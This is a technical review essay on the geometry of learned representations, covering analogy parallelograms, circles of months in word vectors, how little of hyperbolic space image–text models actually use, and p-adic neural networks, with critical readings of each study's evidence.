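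A distinction that applies within only one branch produces a tree. In the animal example, the axis that separates "dog" from "cat" is 0 for both birds. The axis that separates "man" from "woman" also separates "king" from "queen", and a distinction that applies across the whole set like this produces a parallelogram.

The four words again form a square, which violates the four-point condition as strongly as any four points in flat space can. If changing a word's rank moved it three times as far as changing its sex, the square would become a long rectangle, and δ_rel would fall from 0.293 to 0.05. The words would look almost like a tree with a royal branch and a common branch, even though the two attributes would still be independent. So a low δ_rel alone can't distinguish a hierarchy from crossed attributes of unequal strength.

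Without the logarithm, the parallelogram can break. Suppose agreeing on an attribute multiplies the co-occurrence rate by 1.5 and disagreeing multiplies it by 0.5. The rates relative to chance are then 2.25 for full agreement, 0.75 for partial agreement and 0.25 for none. In a table of these raw rates, the two attribute axes have eigenvalues of 2, but the last axis has an eigenvalue of 1, instead of the 0 it has in a table of logarithms. This axis shifts "man" and "queen" in one direction and "woman" and "king" in the other, which breaks the parallelogram. Vectors with too few dimensions to include this weaker axis still form a parallelogram.

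Korchinski and colleagues tested this prediction on Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard benchmark of 19,544 analogies. Vectors built from logarithms completed more analogies than vectors built from raw rates, and their accuracy levelled off as the researchers added dimensions. Accuracy also varied between kinds of analogy. In the model, this happens when some attributes affect co-occurrence more strongly than others.

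Previous researchers found that analogies survive even after one deletes every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". In the model, this happens because the whole vocabulary determines the axis for sex, so a few missing counts barely move it. Analogies in the model also survived when random noise was added and 85% of the possible words were removed.

### Circles and maps from continuous attributes

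Some concepts, such as the time of year, vary continuously. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) find that how often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Each row of the co-occurrence table is therefore the previous row shifted by one month, and the eigenvectors of such a table are waves. The two slowest waves, a sine and a cosine, complete one cycle per year, and using their values for each month as coordinates places the months on a circle.

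Joshua Engels and colleagues had already found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year inside large language models, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025). Karkada and colleagues found the same circles in simple word vectors trained only on counts of word pairs. The circle therefore doesn't depend on a large model or on training it to do calendar arithmetic, although a model may use the circle for it. Karkada and colleagues point out that Saxe and colleagues had obtained a circular hidden representation by training a linear network on artificial data arranged in a ring.

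Faster waves add ripples to the circle, so it isn't perfectly flat. If co-occurrence falls exponentially with the time between months, waves with two cycles per year have at least a quarter of the variance of waves with one. A plot of the two main axes doesn't show these ripples.

Four points aren't enough to distinguish a circle from two crossed attributes, since four evenly spaced months form the same square as man, woman, queen and king. Using all twelve months would reveal the difference, because two yes-or-no attributes provide only four positions.

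Historical years have a beginning and an end, so they lie on an open curve instead of a closed loop. The formula for years is the same exponential decline that Nava and Wyart use for WordNet. It produces nested splits on a tree with branches and waves on a line, which is a tree without branches.

The same explanation applies to places, in two dimensions. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues calculated the axes that would result if co-occurrence depended only on the distance between states. The leading axes varied slowly across the map and matched those of word vectors, specialised text-embedding models and a large language model fairly well. This slow variation also explains why a linear probe can read a year or a location from a few axes. Each additional axis adds finer detail. With r axes, the theory's bound on the squared error falls roughly as 1/r for positions on a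 line and as 1/√r for positions on a map.

As with analogies, the circle doesn't depend on direct co-occurrence between the words involved. Karkada and colleagues removed all the month–month co-occurrence counts from a table of 25,000 words and built 1,000-dimensional vectors from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order, though the plot omitted "May". Words such as "ski" and "beach" carry information about the calendar because they are associated with particular seasons. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

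### What word counts leave out

Both the tree theory and the circle theory apply to methods like word2vec, in which every word has one vector and training uses only pair counts. Language models also learn from word order and much longer stretches of text, and no comparable theory covers their training. The agreement with Gemma's unembedding vectors is therefore an empirical finding.

A more basic problem is that a theory with one fixed vector per word can't describe the effects of context. "May" is both a month and a verb, and word2vec has to represent both with one vector. When Karkada and colleagues gave a language model a prompt that made the meaning clear, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer. Nava and Wyart avoided the problem by leaving out words they couldn't assign to a single WordNet entry. Parse trees also vary by sentence, so pair counts, which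 are the same for every sentence, can't explain them alone.

Words also co-occur when they share a topic, so a theory based on co-occurrence counts predicts similar vectors for "dog" and "leash" even though they are far apart in WordNet. Nava and Wyart's tests wouldn't detect this, because all the words in each tree come from a single WordNet hierarchy.

### Statistics or function?

Park and colleagues prove that the right angles follow if a model can vary these concepts separately. Nava and Wyart reply that the arrangement may be useful but that its usefulness doesn't produce it. The two explanations partly answer different questions, since Park and colleagues' proof doesn't explain why training would produce a model with that ability.

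Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, connect function more closely to training. They assume that a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts determines the next token. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" implies that the next word names a royal person, but not whether that person is male or female. If the model's odds of male versus female don't depend on the other concepts, then the vectors "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" are parallel, at least in the directions that matter for texts that leave sex open.

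They also show that gradient descent, the standard training method, can make such differences parallel without this condition. If the text shows that the ruler is male, the probability of "queen" should be 0. Finite vectors cannot make it exactly 0, so training keeps pushing the vectors for "king" and "queen" further apart. The direction of this push gradually becomes the same for every pair that differs only in sex. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem in which the vectors for the text stay fixed.

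Jiang and colleagues predict parallel differences but not equal lengths, so the four words could form a trapezoid instead of a parallelogram. They also argue that gradient descent tends to make independent concepts nearly perpendicular in the model's own coordinates, even though its output probabilities would allow other angles. Simulations and tests on LLaMA-2 gave the theory some support. It covers only yes-or-no concepts and doesn't explain how a network would learn a taxonomy or a circle. But it suggests that the prediction task and training method, along with word counts, can shape the geometry.

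Words that occur together but belong to different categories would help to separate the explanations. In a model that met Park and colleagues' definition exactly, the "animal" vector would have a dot product of 0 with "leash", as with any word that doesn't name an animal. If the vectors depended only on word counts, the dot product would fall between those for "dog" and for an unrelated word such as "algebra". Park and colleagues compared animals with random words, few of which would be as closely associated with animals as "leash" is. The test should use counts from the model's own training text, since word associations there may differ from those in Wikipedia.

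Researchers could also train a language model on altered text in which animal names appear in their usual places in sentences but no longer occur together more often than chance. If the model still learned the taxonomy, co-occurrence between the animal names couldn't be the cause. Deleting passages that mention two animals would not be enough, because the circle of months still appeared after a similar deletion. The changes would also have to cover associated words such as "fur" and "feathers", while leaving enough normal language for the model to learn from.

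The small departures from 90 degrees could help distinguish the statistical explanation from the functional one without training a new model. Nava and Wyart's artificial vectors can be used to predict which refinements should deviate from a right angle, and by how much. Finding deviations in the same places in Gemma would favour the statistical explanation, whereas Park and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to expect a match. So far, Nava and Wyart report only that both sets of cosines are close to 0 and that the results vary more for the artificial vectors than for Gemma. That difference fits the functional explanation slightly better, but it could also come from whitening, which they applied only to Gemma's vectors.

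## Do networks built in hyperbolic space use its curvature?

Some researchers build networks whose outputs are points in hyperbolic space, where a tree can fit with little distortion. The best-studied examples are models of images and text. Kim, Kim and Jang examined three families of these models in 2026 and found that the trained models' outputs stay almost entirely near the origin, where hyperbolic space is almost flat.

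### How the models should work

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Training pulls the vectors for a photograph and its caption together and pushes those for mismatched pairs apart. CLIP also scales every vector to length 1, so length carries no information. *Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations* (2023) introduces MERU, which maps the encoders' outputs into hyperbolic space and compares them by hyperbolic distance. MERU lets length vary and uses it to represent how general an input is. The caption "a dog" fits many photographs, so its vector should lie near the origin, with the vector for any one photograph of a dog farther out.

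Distance from the origin can't show whether a photograph belongs under "dog" or "car". MERU therefore gives each general concept an *entailment cone*, which opens outward from the concept's point and should contain everything the concept covers. The angle between the cone's axis and its side is

ω = arcsin(2K / (√c·ρ))

Here −c is the curvature, ρ is the length of the concept's coordinate vector, and K is a constant, 0.1 in these models. General concepts have small ρ and wide cones. Let θ be the angle between the cone's axis and the direction from the general concept to the specific one. The basic version of the loss adds a penalty of θ − ω when θ is larger than ω.

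HyCoCLIP, from *Compositional Entailment Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2024), adds pairs of image regions and the phrases that describe them. It treats each region as more general than the whole image, and each phrase as more general than the full caption. PHyCLIP, the third family, splits each representation across 64 hyperbolic spaces.

### How far out the vectors lie

A small enough patch of hyperbolic space is nearly flat, so the curvature matters only if the vectors spread far enough. Kim and colleagues measure this spread with u = √c·ρ. A point with coordinate length ρ lies on a circle of circumference 2πρ around the origin, but its hyperbolic distance from the origin is asinh(u)/√c. The circle is therefore longer than a flat circle of the same radius by a factor of

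H(u) = u / asinh(u)

For the circle of radius 10 in the first section, this factor is about 1,100.

| u | Stretch beyond flat space | Cone half-angle, K = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 90° |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 90° |
| 0.37 | 2.2% | 33° |
| 0.84 | 10% | 14° |
| 1 | 13.5% | 11.5° |
| 5 | 116% | 2.3° |

Kim and colleagues computed u for 500 photographs in each of seven published models: three versions of MERU, two of HyCoCLIP and two of PHyCLIP. The largest value was 0.37, in a PHyCLIP model, and u never exceeded 0.30 in MERU or 0.21 in HyCoCLIP. Captions lay closer to the origin than photographs did.

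Curvature this slight hardly helps to represent a tree. In a three-leaf star with its leaves at u = 0.37, any two leaves are 1.74 branch lengths apart in hyperbolic space, compared with 1.73 in flat space and 2 in the tree.

The published models had all reached the lowest curvature their software allowed, c = 0.1. Kim and colleagues retrained the three families on 13.1 million image–text pairs, with and without a much lower limit of 0.001. With the lower limit, c in the base-size HyCoCLIP fell to 0.009, but its vectors became about three times as long, so u fell only from 0.202 to 0.195. In MERU, u fell from 0.30 to 0.18.

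HyCoCLIP's average retrieval scores rose by 0.7 to 1.6 points after this change, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.35. This shows that c alone is a poor predictor of a model's performance. The stretch was under 1% in both versions, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of removing the curvature.

### Cones as wide as half the space

When u is 0.2 or less, the formula for the cone takes the arcsine of a number that is at least 1, and the software sets the half-angle to 90 degrees. The cone then covers half the space, everything beyond a wall through the concept's point. The average caption had a u below 0.2 in every published model.

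In the retrained HyCoCLIP models, at most 0.4% of photographs fell outside their captions' cones. A rate this low would normally suggest that a model has learned which concepts are more general, but photographs can easily fall inside cones this wide. In most of the comparisons, matched photographs still fell inside much more often than mismatched ones. But a photograph can fall inside its caption's cone because their embeddings point in similar directions, which CLIP's ordinary training already encourages.

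With this formula, training can also reduce the penalty without learning any order, because lowering c widens the cones. For a caption vector of length 2, the cone's half-angle is 5.7 degrees when c is 1, 18 degrees when c is 0.1 and 90 degrees when c is 0.01. Lowering c therefore brings photographs inside the cone without moving them to more suitable places.

In six training runs of MERU and HyCoCLIP, Kim and colleagues found that while c was falling, the cone loss pushed it down at every step they measured. In each run's median step, this push was about 10 to 140 times as strong as the effect on c of the loss that matches photographs with captions.

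The shortcut isn't the whole explanation, because c also fell to its lower limit without the cone loss, though it took about 10,000 steps instead of 7,400. Early in these runs, u rose to about 1.6 or 1.7, where the stretch is around 30%, before falling to about 0.34 by step 11,000. In the two runs continued to step 40,000, it fell to about 0.10. Training therefore reached a clearly curved arrangement and then left it. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, may cause part of this contraction, so the contraction doesn't prove that flat vectors suit the task better.

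### Does distance from the origin encode generality?

A nearly flat model could still place general concepts near the origin. To test this, Kim and colleagues used CIFAR-100, an image dataset whose 100 classes are grouped into broader ones. They counted how often a specific class lay farther from the origin than its own broader class, then compared this with random pairings of specific and broader classes.

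In the base-size published models, the more specific class was farther out in 35 to 61% of the true pairs, and no model did detectably better than its random pairings. The largest difference in any published hyperbolic model was about 5 percentage points, in the wrong direction. However, in simulations, a true effect had to be about 13.5 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time, so the test could easily miss a weaker one.

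The test would also miss the simplest ordering, in which every broad class lies at one distance and every specific class lies farther out. The true and random pairings would then both score 100%, and the difference would be zero. The raw scores of 35 to 61% rule out that arrangement here, but specific classes could still have a weaker overall tendency to lie farther out.

Some order did appear in material closer to the models' training data. Full captions lay farther from the origin than captions of their own regions more often than under random pairing, even in MERU, which was not trained on regions. CLIP's vectors, measured before scaling to length 1, showed the opposite pattern. But the lengths helped little in telling which captions belonged together. In the published base-size models, they explained at most 0.025% of the variance beyond what the angles explained.

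Angles also account for an earlier sign of hierarchy, that distances between classes correlate more strongly with WordNet distances in the base-size MERU (0.49) than in CLIP (0.37). Adding differences in length to the angles explained at most another 0.3% of the variance in any hyperbolic model. Length was unlikely to add much, because the comparison used only the specific classes, not the broader ones.

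### A flat model with the same kind of cones

In *Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations*, MERU beat CLIP on 22 of 24 retrieval scores, by up to 2.5 points. But *Are "Hierarchical" Visual Representations Hierarchical?* (2023) found almost no difference between the two models in how well they recovered broad and narrow classes across twelve data sets.

CLIP is also an odd choice of flat baseline, since its vectors all lie on a sphere and can't vary in length. Chou and Alam therefore built EuCLIP in *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024). EuCLIP lets vectors vary in length in ordinary flat space, compares them by squared straight-line distance, and uses flat entailment cones. Chou and Alam trained all three models on the same data.

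| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 data sets |
|---|---|---|
| EuCLIP | 35.2% | 35.8% |
| CLIP | 34.7% | 34.9% |
| MERU | 33.8% | 34.2% |

This comparison gives EuCLIP an advantage, because Chou and Alam tuned its settings on a smaller model and left MERU's as published. The smaller models allow a fairer test, since some pairs share every listed setting except geometry. With squared distances and the cone loss, the flat version scored 28.4% on ImageNet and the hyperbolic one 27.5%. Removing the cone loss lowered the scores to 27.7% and 25.7%. With plain distances, no cone loss and the encoders' usual final normalisation layer, they were 25.1% and 24.6%. The flat version scored higher in all three pairs, but the published scores have no error bars, so the smallest gap may be noise.

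That normalisation layer had a much larger effect than geometry did. EuCLIP omits it, and restoring it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 35.2% to 29.5%, because the layer restricts how vector lengths can vary. A researcher who built a Euclidean baseline with this layer could easily have attributed the poor result to the geometry.

Chou and Alam also reported that c fell to its lower limit in all their hyperbolic models of this scale and in the published MERU models. They argue that 512-dimensional flat space already has ample room, which agrees with the volume bounds given earlier. Captions and photographs settled at different distances from the origin only when the researchers added the cone loss. The separation therefore came from the rule, built into that loss, that captions are more general than photographs.

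### Why HyCoCLIP does better

HyCoCLIP has a clearer advantage over CLIP than MERU does. In *ARGENT*, Huynh, Souri and colleagues (2026) trained base-size versions of all three models on the same 20.5 million image–text pairs. HyCoCLIP reached 43.1% on ImageNet, against 36.9% for CLIP and 36.2% for MERU. But HyCoCLIP also learned from labelled regions within the images, which the other two models did not use.

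Kim and colleagues found the same division when they searched for images by broad categories. At base size, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP had an average precision of 0.33 to 0.34, while CLIP and MERU had 0.18 to 0.19. MERU is hyperbolic but performed like CLIP, so the advantage is associated with region training rather than hyperbolic space. Confirming this would require a flat model trained on regions, which neither comparison includes.

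*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues for ordering concepts by distance from the origin. A concept bottleneck model describes an image with a limited number of named concepts before classifying it. With a tight limit on concepts, the version built on HyCoCLIP was 69.9% accurate on a set of scene photographs, compared with 51.1% for MERU and 51.7% for CLIP. With a looser limit, the scores were 72.3%, 69.7% and 67.3%, respectively. The paper attributes HyCoCLIP's lead to training that orders concepts by how specific they are, and concludes from MERU's weak result that hyperbolic geometry alone is not enough.

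CLIP was at a disadvantage in this test because its vectors all have the same length, which gives all its concepts cones of the same width. Region training could also explain HyCoCLIP's lead over MERU. To test this, one could shuffle the lengths of HyCoCLIP's concept vectors while keeping their directions. If accuracy hardly fell, order by distance from the origin could not be the reason for the lead.

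### ARGENT's repair

Huynh and colleagues independently noticed that the cones widen until they stop distinguishing anything. They attribute this mainly to short vectors, and Kim and colleagues mainly to falling curvature, but either change lowers √c·ρ. ARGENT, their modified version of HyCoCLIP, drops the cone's width from the loss and penalises the angle θ directly. When it compares a region with its whole image, it reduces the penalty for pairs that are already close, so that training doesn't force near-identical images apart.

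Without the cones, the vectors drifted away from the origin. Huynh and colleagues therefore added a term that discourages very short and very long vectors:

‖x‖² − log ‖x‖

This term alone is smallest when the vectors have length 0.71. If c stays near 0.1, that gives a u of 0.22 and a stretch of 0.8%. The other parts of the loss may hold the vectors farther out, but the added term doesn't push them toward a strongly curved arrangement. Kim and colleagues could not measure u in ARGENT because its code and trained models were not available at the time of their audit.

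ARGENT beat HyCoCLIP on ImageNet by 0.9 to 1.7 points, depending on model size. Across sixteen classification data sets, its average score ranged from 0.8 points below HyCoCLIP's to 0.7 points above. ARGENT's most striking results were on a new measure of hierarchy, which checks whether an image's own captions, from vague to detailed, have smaller values of θ than unrelated captions.

The score is based on θ, the same angle that ARGENT's loss reduces, so a high score partly reflects what the model was trained to do. When Huynh and colleagues used the new loss in a small MERU model, the score rose from 73.5 to 95.5 out of 100. Classification accuracy fell from 20.8% to 20.6%, and the average WordNet distance between the model's answers and the correct ones improved only from 5.07 to 4.98. Since θ is also defined in flat space, training a flat model with the same loss would show whether ARGENT's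 gains depend on curvature.

### Painting styles in a curved space

*Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks*, the comparison of flat and hyperbolic classifiers mentioned earlier, gives better evidence that curvature can change what a model learns. The dataset had 81,446 paintings in 27 styles, which served as the classes, and a hand-built tree of how the styles descend from one another. A small network used CLIP's features to place each painting in flat or hyperbolic space, and an extra loss pushed the distances between the styles' reference points to match the tree.

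This model's points reach the curved region, unlike those of the image–text models. In the two-dimensional example, the style points lie on average 0.561 from the centre of a disk whose edge is at 0.577, which gives a u of about 35 and roughly an eightfold stretch. However, all 27 points are nearly the same distance from the centre, so the curvature affects the distances between styles but does not rank the styles by generality.

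The study reports 150 fits across different dimensions, curvatures and strengths of the extra loss. It measures how many of a style's siblings and cousins appear among a painting's nearest neighbours. When the best curvature was chosen for each of 18 matched pairs of fits, the hyperbolic models led by an average of 8.7 percentage points for siblings and 15.2 for cousins.

The sibling figure doesn't fit the study's other results. The hyperbolic score stayed near 0.19 in every dimension, while the flat score started higher and fell only to 0.142, so the average gap could not have been more than about 5 points. A gap of about 5 points in all but the lowest dimensions is the safer reading.

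The study's own baselines show what each geometry added to CLIP's features.

| Method | Correct style | Siblings found | Cousins found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat space | 65.9% | 0.136 | 0.249 |
| Hyperbolic space | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.296 |
| Logistic regression on CLIP's features | 64.1% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Nearest neighbours in CLIP's features | 63.5% | 0.160 | 0.277 |

These are the most accurate fits in each geometry. The flat model's lead over logistic regression is small, and logistic regression did better when every style counted equally (61.1% against 55.4%), so the study concludes that flat prototypes add nothing detectable to CLIP's features. The hyperbolic model improved on CLIP's neighbourhoods but lost several points of accuracy.

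The study doesn't claim that either geometry represents the whole tree better. Average distortion was slightly lower in flat space. Which geometry had the higher rank correlation with the tree's distances depended on whether the researchers used the hand-built tree or one derived from image features. The curved space helped keep related styles close together, which is a narrower result than reproducing their family tree.

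The website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the study without naming a workshop or track, and the August 2026 version is marked "Preprint". The listing therefore doesn't show that the paper passed review for the main conference.

### Hyperbolic language models

Researchers have also put hyperbolic components into language models. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small linear correction to them. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* describes HypLoRA, a variant by Menglin Yang and others that maps a vector into hyperbolic space, applies the correction there and maps the result back. As with the hyperbolic probe for parse trees, these mappings make the correction non-linear, so the right baseline is a non-linear Euclidean correction with the same number of trainable parameters and the same amount of tuning.

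In *HELM*, He, Anand and colleagues train language models of up to about a billion parameters entirely in hyperbolic space. They report gains of up to 4% over the flat architectures used in LLaMA and DeepSeek, on tests that include school science and general knowledge. One version contains several subnetworks, each with its own curvature, and sends each token to a few of them.

The 4% is the largest reported gain, not the average. On MMLU, one of the tests, guessing gives 25%, so a lead of a few points near that level could come from variation between training runs.

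Even a baseline of the same size, with the same training text and equally careful tuning, would leave several possible causes. HELM changes how the network adds vectors together, normalises them and encodes word order, as well as how it computes attention. A standard language model scores two tokens by the dot product of a query vector q and a key vector k. HELM uses minus the squared hyperbolic distance between them. At small u this is close to

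−‖q − k‖² = 2q·k − ‖q‖² − ‖k‖²

The term ‖q‖² is the same for every key, so it cancels when the model turns the scores into weights, leaving ordinary dot-product attention with a penalty on long keys. If u is small in HELM, a flat model with that penalty might show the same gain. If u is large, curvature could matter much more than it does in MERU or HyCoCLIP. Measuring u in the trained HELM models would show which case applies.

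### What a performance gain can show

A higher score shows that a whole training recipe works better than its baseline. The recipes compared here differ in training data, normalisation, loss functions and tuning as well as geometry, and some of these differences affect the score more than geometry does.

If u is small in the finished model, curvature can't directly explain how that model produces its answers. In the published base-size MERU and HyCoCLIP models, the median ratio between hyperbolic and straight-line distances was 0.998 to 0.999. Curvature could still have helped the vectors reach better directions during training, since u was above 1 for a time in some of the training runs.

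A gain that depends on curvature may not come from a hierarchy, as the ring of painting styles illustrates. A model could also order concepts hierarchically without curvature, using cones in flat space like those in EuCLIP. Claims about hierarchy should therefore be tested separately, for example by checking whether true parents lie nearer the origin than random ones and whether the cones exclude anything that direction alone would not.

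The most direct test of curvature is to vary it and keep everything else the same. Chen and colleagues did this with their hyperbolic probe for parse trees, and the probe's advantage disappeared as the curvature approached zero. For image–text models, the experiment would have to hold u near 0.2 in some runs and above 1 in others, with the same data and equally careful tuning. Fixing c at different values would not be enough, because HyCoCLIP lengthened its vectors when c fell.

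## What do networks built on tree distances alone show?

Hyperbolic space only approximates a tree, and the image–text models built in it barely use its curvature. The *p-adic numbers* have distances that are exactly ultrametric, so a few researchers have proposed building networks from them instead of from real numbers. Any set of representations in such a network would automatically form a tree.

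### Distance by divisibility

The p-adic distance between two different whole numbers, for a prime p, is 1 divided by the highest power of p that divides their difference. With p = 2, the numbers 1 and 9 differ by 8, so their distance is 1/8. 1 and 3 differ by 2, so they are 1/2 apart. 1 and 2 differ by 1, which 2 does not divide, so they are 1 apart. The triangle 1, 3, 9 has sides of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/8, and its two longest sides are equal, as an ultrametric requires.

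The rule extends to fractions, where a factor of p in the denominator increases the distance. For example, 0 and 1/2 are 2 apart when p = 2. A *p-adic integer* is a number whose distance from 0 is at most 1. Every whole number is a p-adic integer.

The nested balls form a tree. With p = 2, all whole numbers lie in one ball, within distance 1 of each other. This ball splits into the even and the odd numbers, and the members of each half lie within 1/2 of each other. The odd numbers split again into those that leave a remainder of 1 and those that leave 3 when divided by 4, and so on. In binary, the last digit of a number determines the first branch, the digit before it determines the next, and two numbers are close if they follow the same branches for many steps.

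The four animals from earlier fit into this tree if dog is 0, cat is 2, eagle is 1 and parrot is 3. Siblings are then 1/2 apart and all other pairs are 1 apart, the same ratio as the original distances of 2 and 4. This takes one coordinate, whereas an exact copy in flat space needs three. But averages are no longer meaningful, since the average of dog and cat is 1, the code for eagle.

### Linear models without a sign

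A real-valued linear classifier computes wx + b and checks whether the result is positive. The p-adic numbers have no order, so Martins's classifier checks size instead, and accepts x if wx + b is a p-adic integer. With one input, this rule accepts exactly the numbers in one ball, which is one branch of the tree. If no ball separates the two classes, Martins builds the tree of training examples and picks the branch with the fewest errors.

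With several inputs, p-adic and real linear classifiers can solve different problems. A 2-adic classifier can detect whether exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, which no real linear classifier can do, because (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 is a 2-adic integer exactly when x₁ + x₂ is odd. But p-adic linear classifiers can't check whether at least k inputs are 1, which is easy for real ones. Martins shows that p-adic classifiers can do this check if they have a hidden layer.

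Regression also differs from the ordinary least-squares kind, where the best-fit line may miss every training point. Martins minimises the largest p-adic error and proves that, under mild conditions, some best fit with d inputs passes exactly through d + 1 of the training points. Baker, McCallum and Pattinson (2025), in *Linear Regression in p-adic metric spaces*, minimise the sum of the errors and prove that every best fit passes through at least d + 1 points. They see this as an advantage for hierarchical data, where a value halfway between two observed items often makes no sense.

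### A small semantic network

Martins's main example, adapted from a 1968 semantic network by Quillian, is a taxonomy of 15 concepts, from "living thing" down to "robin" and "salmon", with facts such as "a canary can sing". In 1990, David Rumelhart built a real-valued network with two non-linear hidden layers that could answer questions about such facts. The p-adic version has one hidden layer and is linear throughout, and Martins chose the concepts' codes by hand.

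| Concept | Code | In binary |
|---|---|---|
| animal | 6 | 110 |
| bird | 18 | 10010 |
| fish | 26 | 11010 |
| robin | 66 | 1000010 |
| canary | 98 | 1100010 |

The test for "is a bird" accepts numbers whose binary form ends in 0010. Bird, robin and canary pass, while animal and fish fail. The test for "can move" accepts the larger ball of numbers ending in 10, which contains all the animals.

A general concept's ball contains its descendants, but the concept's own code doesn't lie between theirs. For example, bird and fish are 1/8 apart, yet each is 1/4 from animal. No ultrametric can place a parent closer to both of its children than they are to each other, because the two longest sides of any triangle in an ultrametric are equal. A concept's generality is therefore reflected in the size of its ball rather than in its distances to other concepts.

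Colours don't follow the taxonomy, since roses, robins and salmon are red while daisies, canaries and sunfish are yellow. Martins represents colour with a second p-adic coordinate, which has its own tree. A third coordinate handles the pine, an exception to the rule that plants have leaves.

This solves the problem of crossed attributes for classification but not for distance. The usual distance between p-adic vectors is the largest of their coordinate distances, which is still ultrametric. If sex and rank each get a coordinate of 0 or 1, man, woman, king and queen are all 1 apart. The distances don't show that "man" differs from "king" in one respect and from "queen" in two. The attributes can be read only from the separate coordinates, much as they would be from separate directions in Euclidean space.

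Three real coordinates are also enough here, although Martins says that real numbers don't allow such a compact linear network. The 15 concepts can go around a circle in the order of a list that finishes each branch before starting the next. Every branch then occupies an unbroken arc, and a straight line can cut off any arc. If the list begins "living thing, plant, tree, pine, oak, flower, rose, daisy", the plants with leaves also form an arc. A third coordinate, +1 for red and −1 for yellow, encodes the colours, and a large negative weight can rule out combinations such as "is a" with "fly". The p-adic network therefore needs one fewer coordinate than the real network for the taxonomy alone, but the same number for the full set of facts.

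Martins compared the p-adic network with a real-valued version of Rumelhart's network on 1,680 true and false statements, a fifth of which were held out for testing. Both fitted the training data perfectly and did about equally well on the held-out statements. However, the p-adic network started with the hand-made codes and learned only the weights applied to them, whereas the real-valued network had to learn its own representations. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that supplying the tree improved generalisation.

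### Training and noise

Martins trains classifiers with several inputs by choosing the weights' digits one place at a time and keeping the most promising candidates. With d inputs and digits in base p, each step tries p^(d+1) combinations for every candidate. When p = 2, that is 16 combinations for three inputs, but a 232-digit number of them for 768 inputs, the width of BERT's smaller version. Martins calls the method a proof of concept.

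Gradient descent, the usual alternative, doesn't work because a small enough change to the weights doesn't change the size of any nonzero error. Baker and colleagues give the example of fitting a line to the points (0, 0), (1, 1), and so on up to (4, 4), with p = 3. The line y = x fits exactly. The lines y = 4x and y = 10x have total errors of 10/9 and 10/27, and both are among infinitely many local minima with no slope leading to the right answer.

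Mihara (2026), in *p-adic Linear Regression for Random Sampling with Digitwise Noise*, adds that small p-adic steps never add up to a large one. For example, repeatedly adding multiples of 8 to a number never moves it more than a 2-adic distance of 1/8 from where it started. Summing squared errors doesn't work as a loss either, because the sum can be small even when every error is large. If 1,024 errors each equal 1, their squares add up to 1,024, which has a 2-adic size of 1/1,024. The loss therefore has to add up the sizes of the errors as real numbers, and that sum is flat almost everywhere.

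Ordinary noise is also a problem, because an error of 1 turns robin's code from 66 into 67, which moves it to the other half of the tree. Mihara instead considers noise that replaces digits at random in a minority of the data points. Mihara's algorithm starts with the lowest digit. It picks a few points at random, finds the equations they all satisfy, and counts how many other points also satisfy them. A high count suggests that the chosen points are free of noise, so the algorithm adds more points until they determine the answer, then moves on to the next digit. The algorithm needs plenty of data, with well under half of the points corrupted. In general, even a close approximation to the best fit is hard to compute, so Mihara argues that practical methods have to be heuristic.

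Another approach avoids minimising a loss. Newton's method for solving equations has a p-adic version with strong guarantees, and Martins suggests writing training as an equation that this method could solve. *p-adic Character Neural Network* (2026) similarly reduces its training problem to polynomial equations over the whole numbers modulo a power of p. Neither proposal has yet produced a practical way to train a large p-adic network.

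### Van der Put networks

The largest experiments are in *v-PuNNs* (N'guessan, 2025), which introduces *van der Put neural networks*. Each unit corresponds to one p-adic ball. It outputs its own coefficient if the input lies in that ball and almost zero otherwise, so the active units trace the path from the root to the input's leaf. Marius van der Put showed in 1968 that sums of such units can represent any continuous function on the p-adic integers.

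N'guessan states that a tree with K levels below the root needs only one unit for each ball above the leaf level. This count is too low, because a root with two leaves would get a single unit, which gives both leaves the same value. Adding a unit for each ball at the leaf level fixes the theorem but makes an already impractical network larger. With N'guessan's settings for WordNet, p = 409 and 18 levels, even the original count is about 10⁴⁴ units.

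The network N'guessan built has 3,018,420 parameters. At each level, it predicts a node's position among its siblings from the parent's position among the parent's own siblings. All third children at a given level therefore share parameters, even if they are in different branches. This sharing weakens the claim that each parameter belongs to one subtree, and the network's promised interpretability depends on that claim.

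N'guessan trains the network in two ways. The first tries raising and lowering each digit by 1 and keeps any change that reduces the loss. The second stores a real number behind each digit, updates it with Adam, a standard gradient method, and rounds the result to a digit. The p-adic network scored better overall with the second method, which still relies on ordinary gradients of a smooth substitute for the loss.

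| Hierarchy | Leaves | Training | "Leaf accuracy" | "Root accuracy" | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet nouns | 52,427 | digit search | 100% | 37.4% | 2.1 min |
| WordNet nouns | 52,427 | Adam and rounding | 99.96% | 100% | 16.6 min |
| Gene Ontology (protein functions) | 27,638 | Adam and rounding | 96.9% | 100% | 50 s |
| Mammal species | 12,205 | Adam and rounding | 95.8% | 99.3% | 3.1 min |

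"Leaf accuracy" is the share of leaves for which one digit is correct, whether or not the rest of the path is. This is why the digit search could score 100% at the leaves while getting most of the roots wrong.

A more basic problem is that the network's input already contains the answer. N'guessan encodes each leaf's path as a number, gives the network that number, and asks for the digits of the path, which simple arithmetic can extract perfectly without training. The network receives no text, image or other description of the item, so its scores show that it can store and return a tree it was given, not that it could place a new word in WordNet. Even that tree is simplified, because each word can have only one parent.

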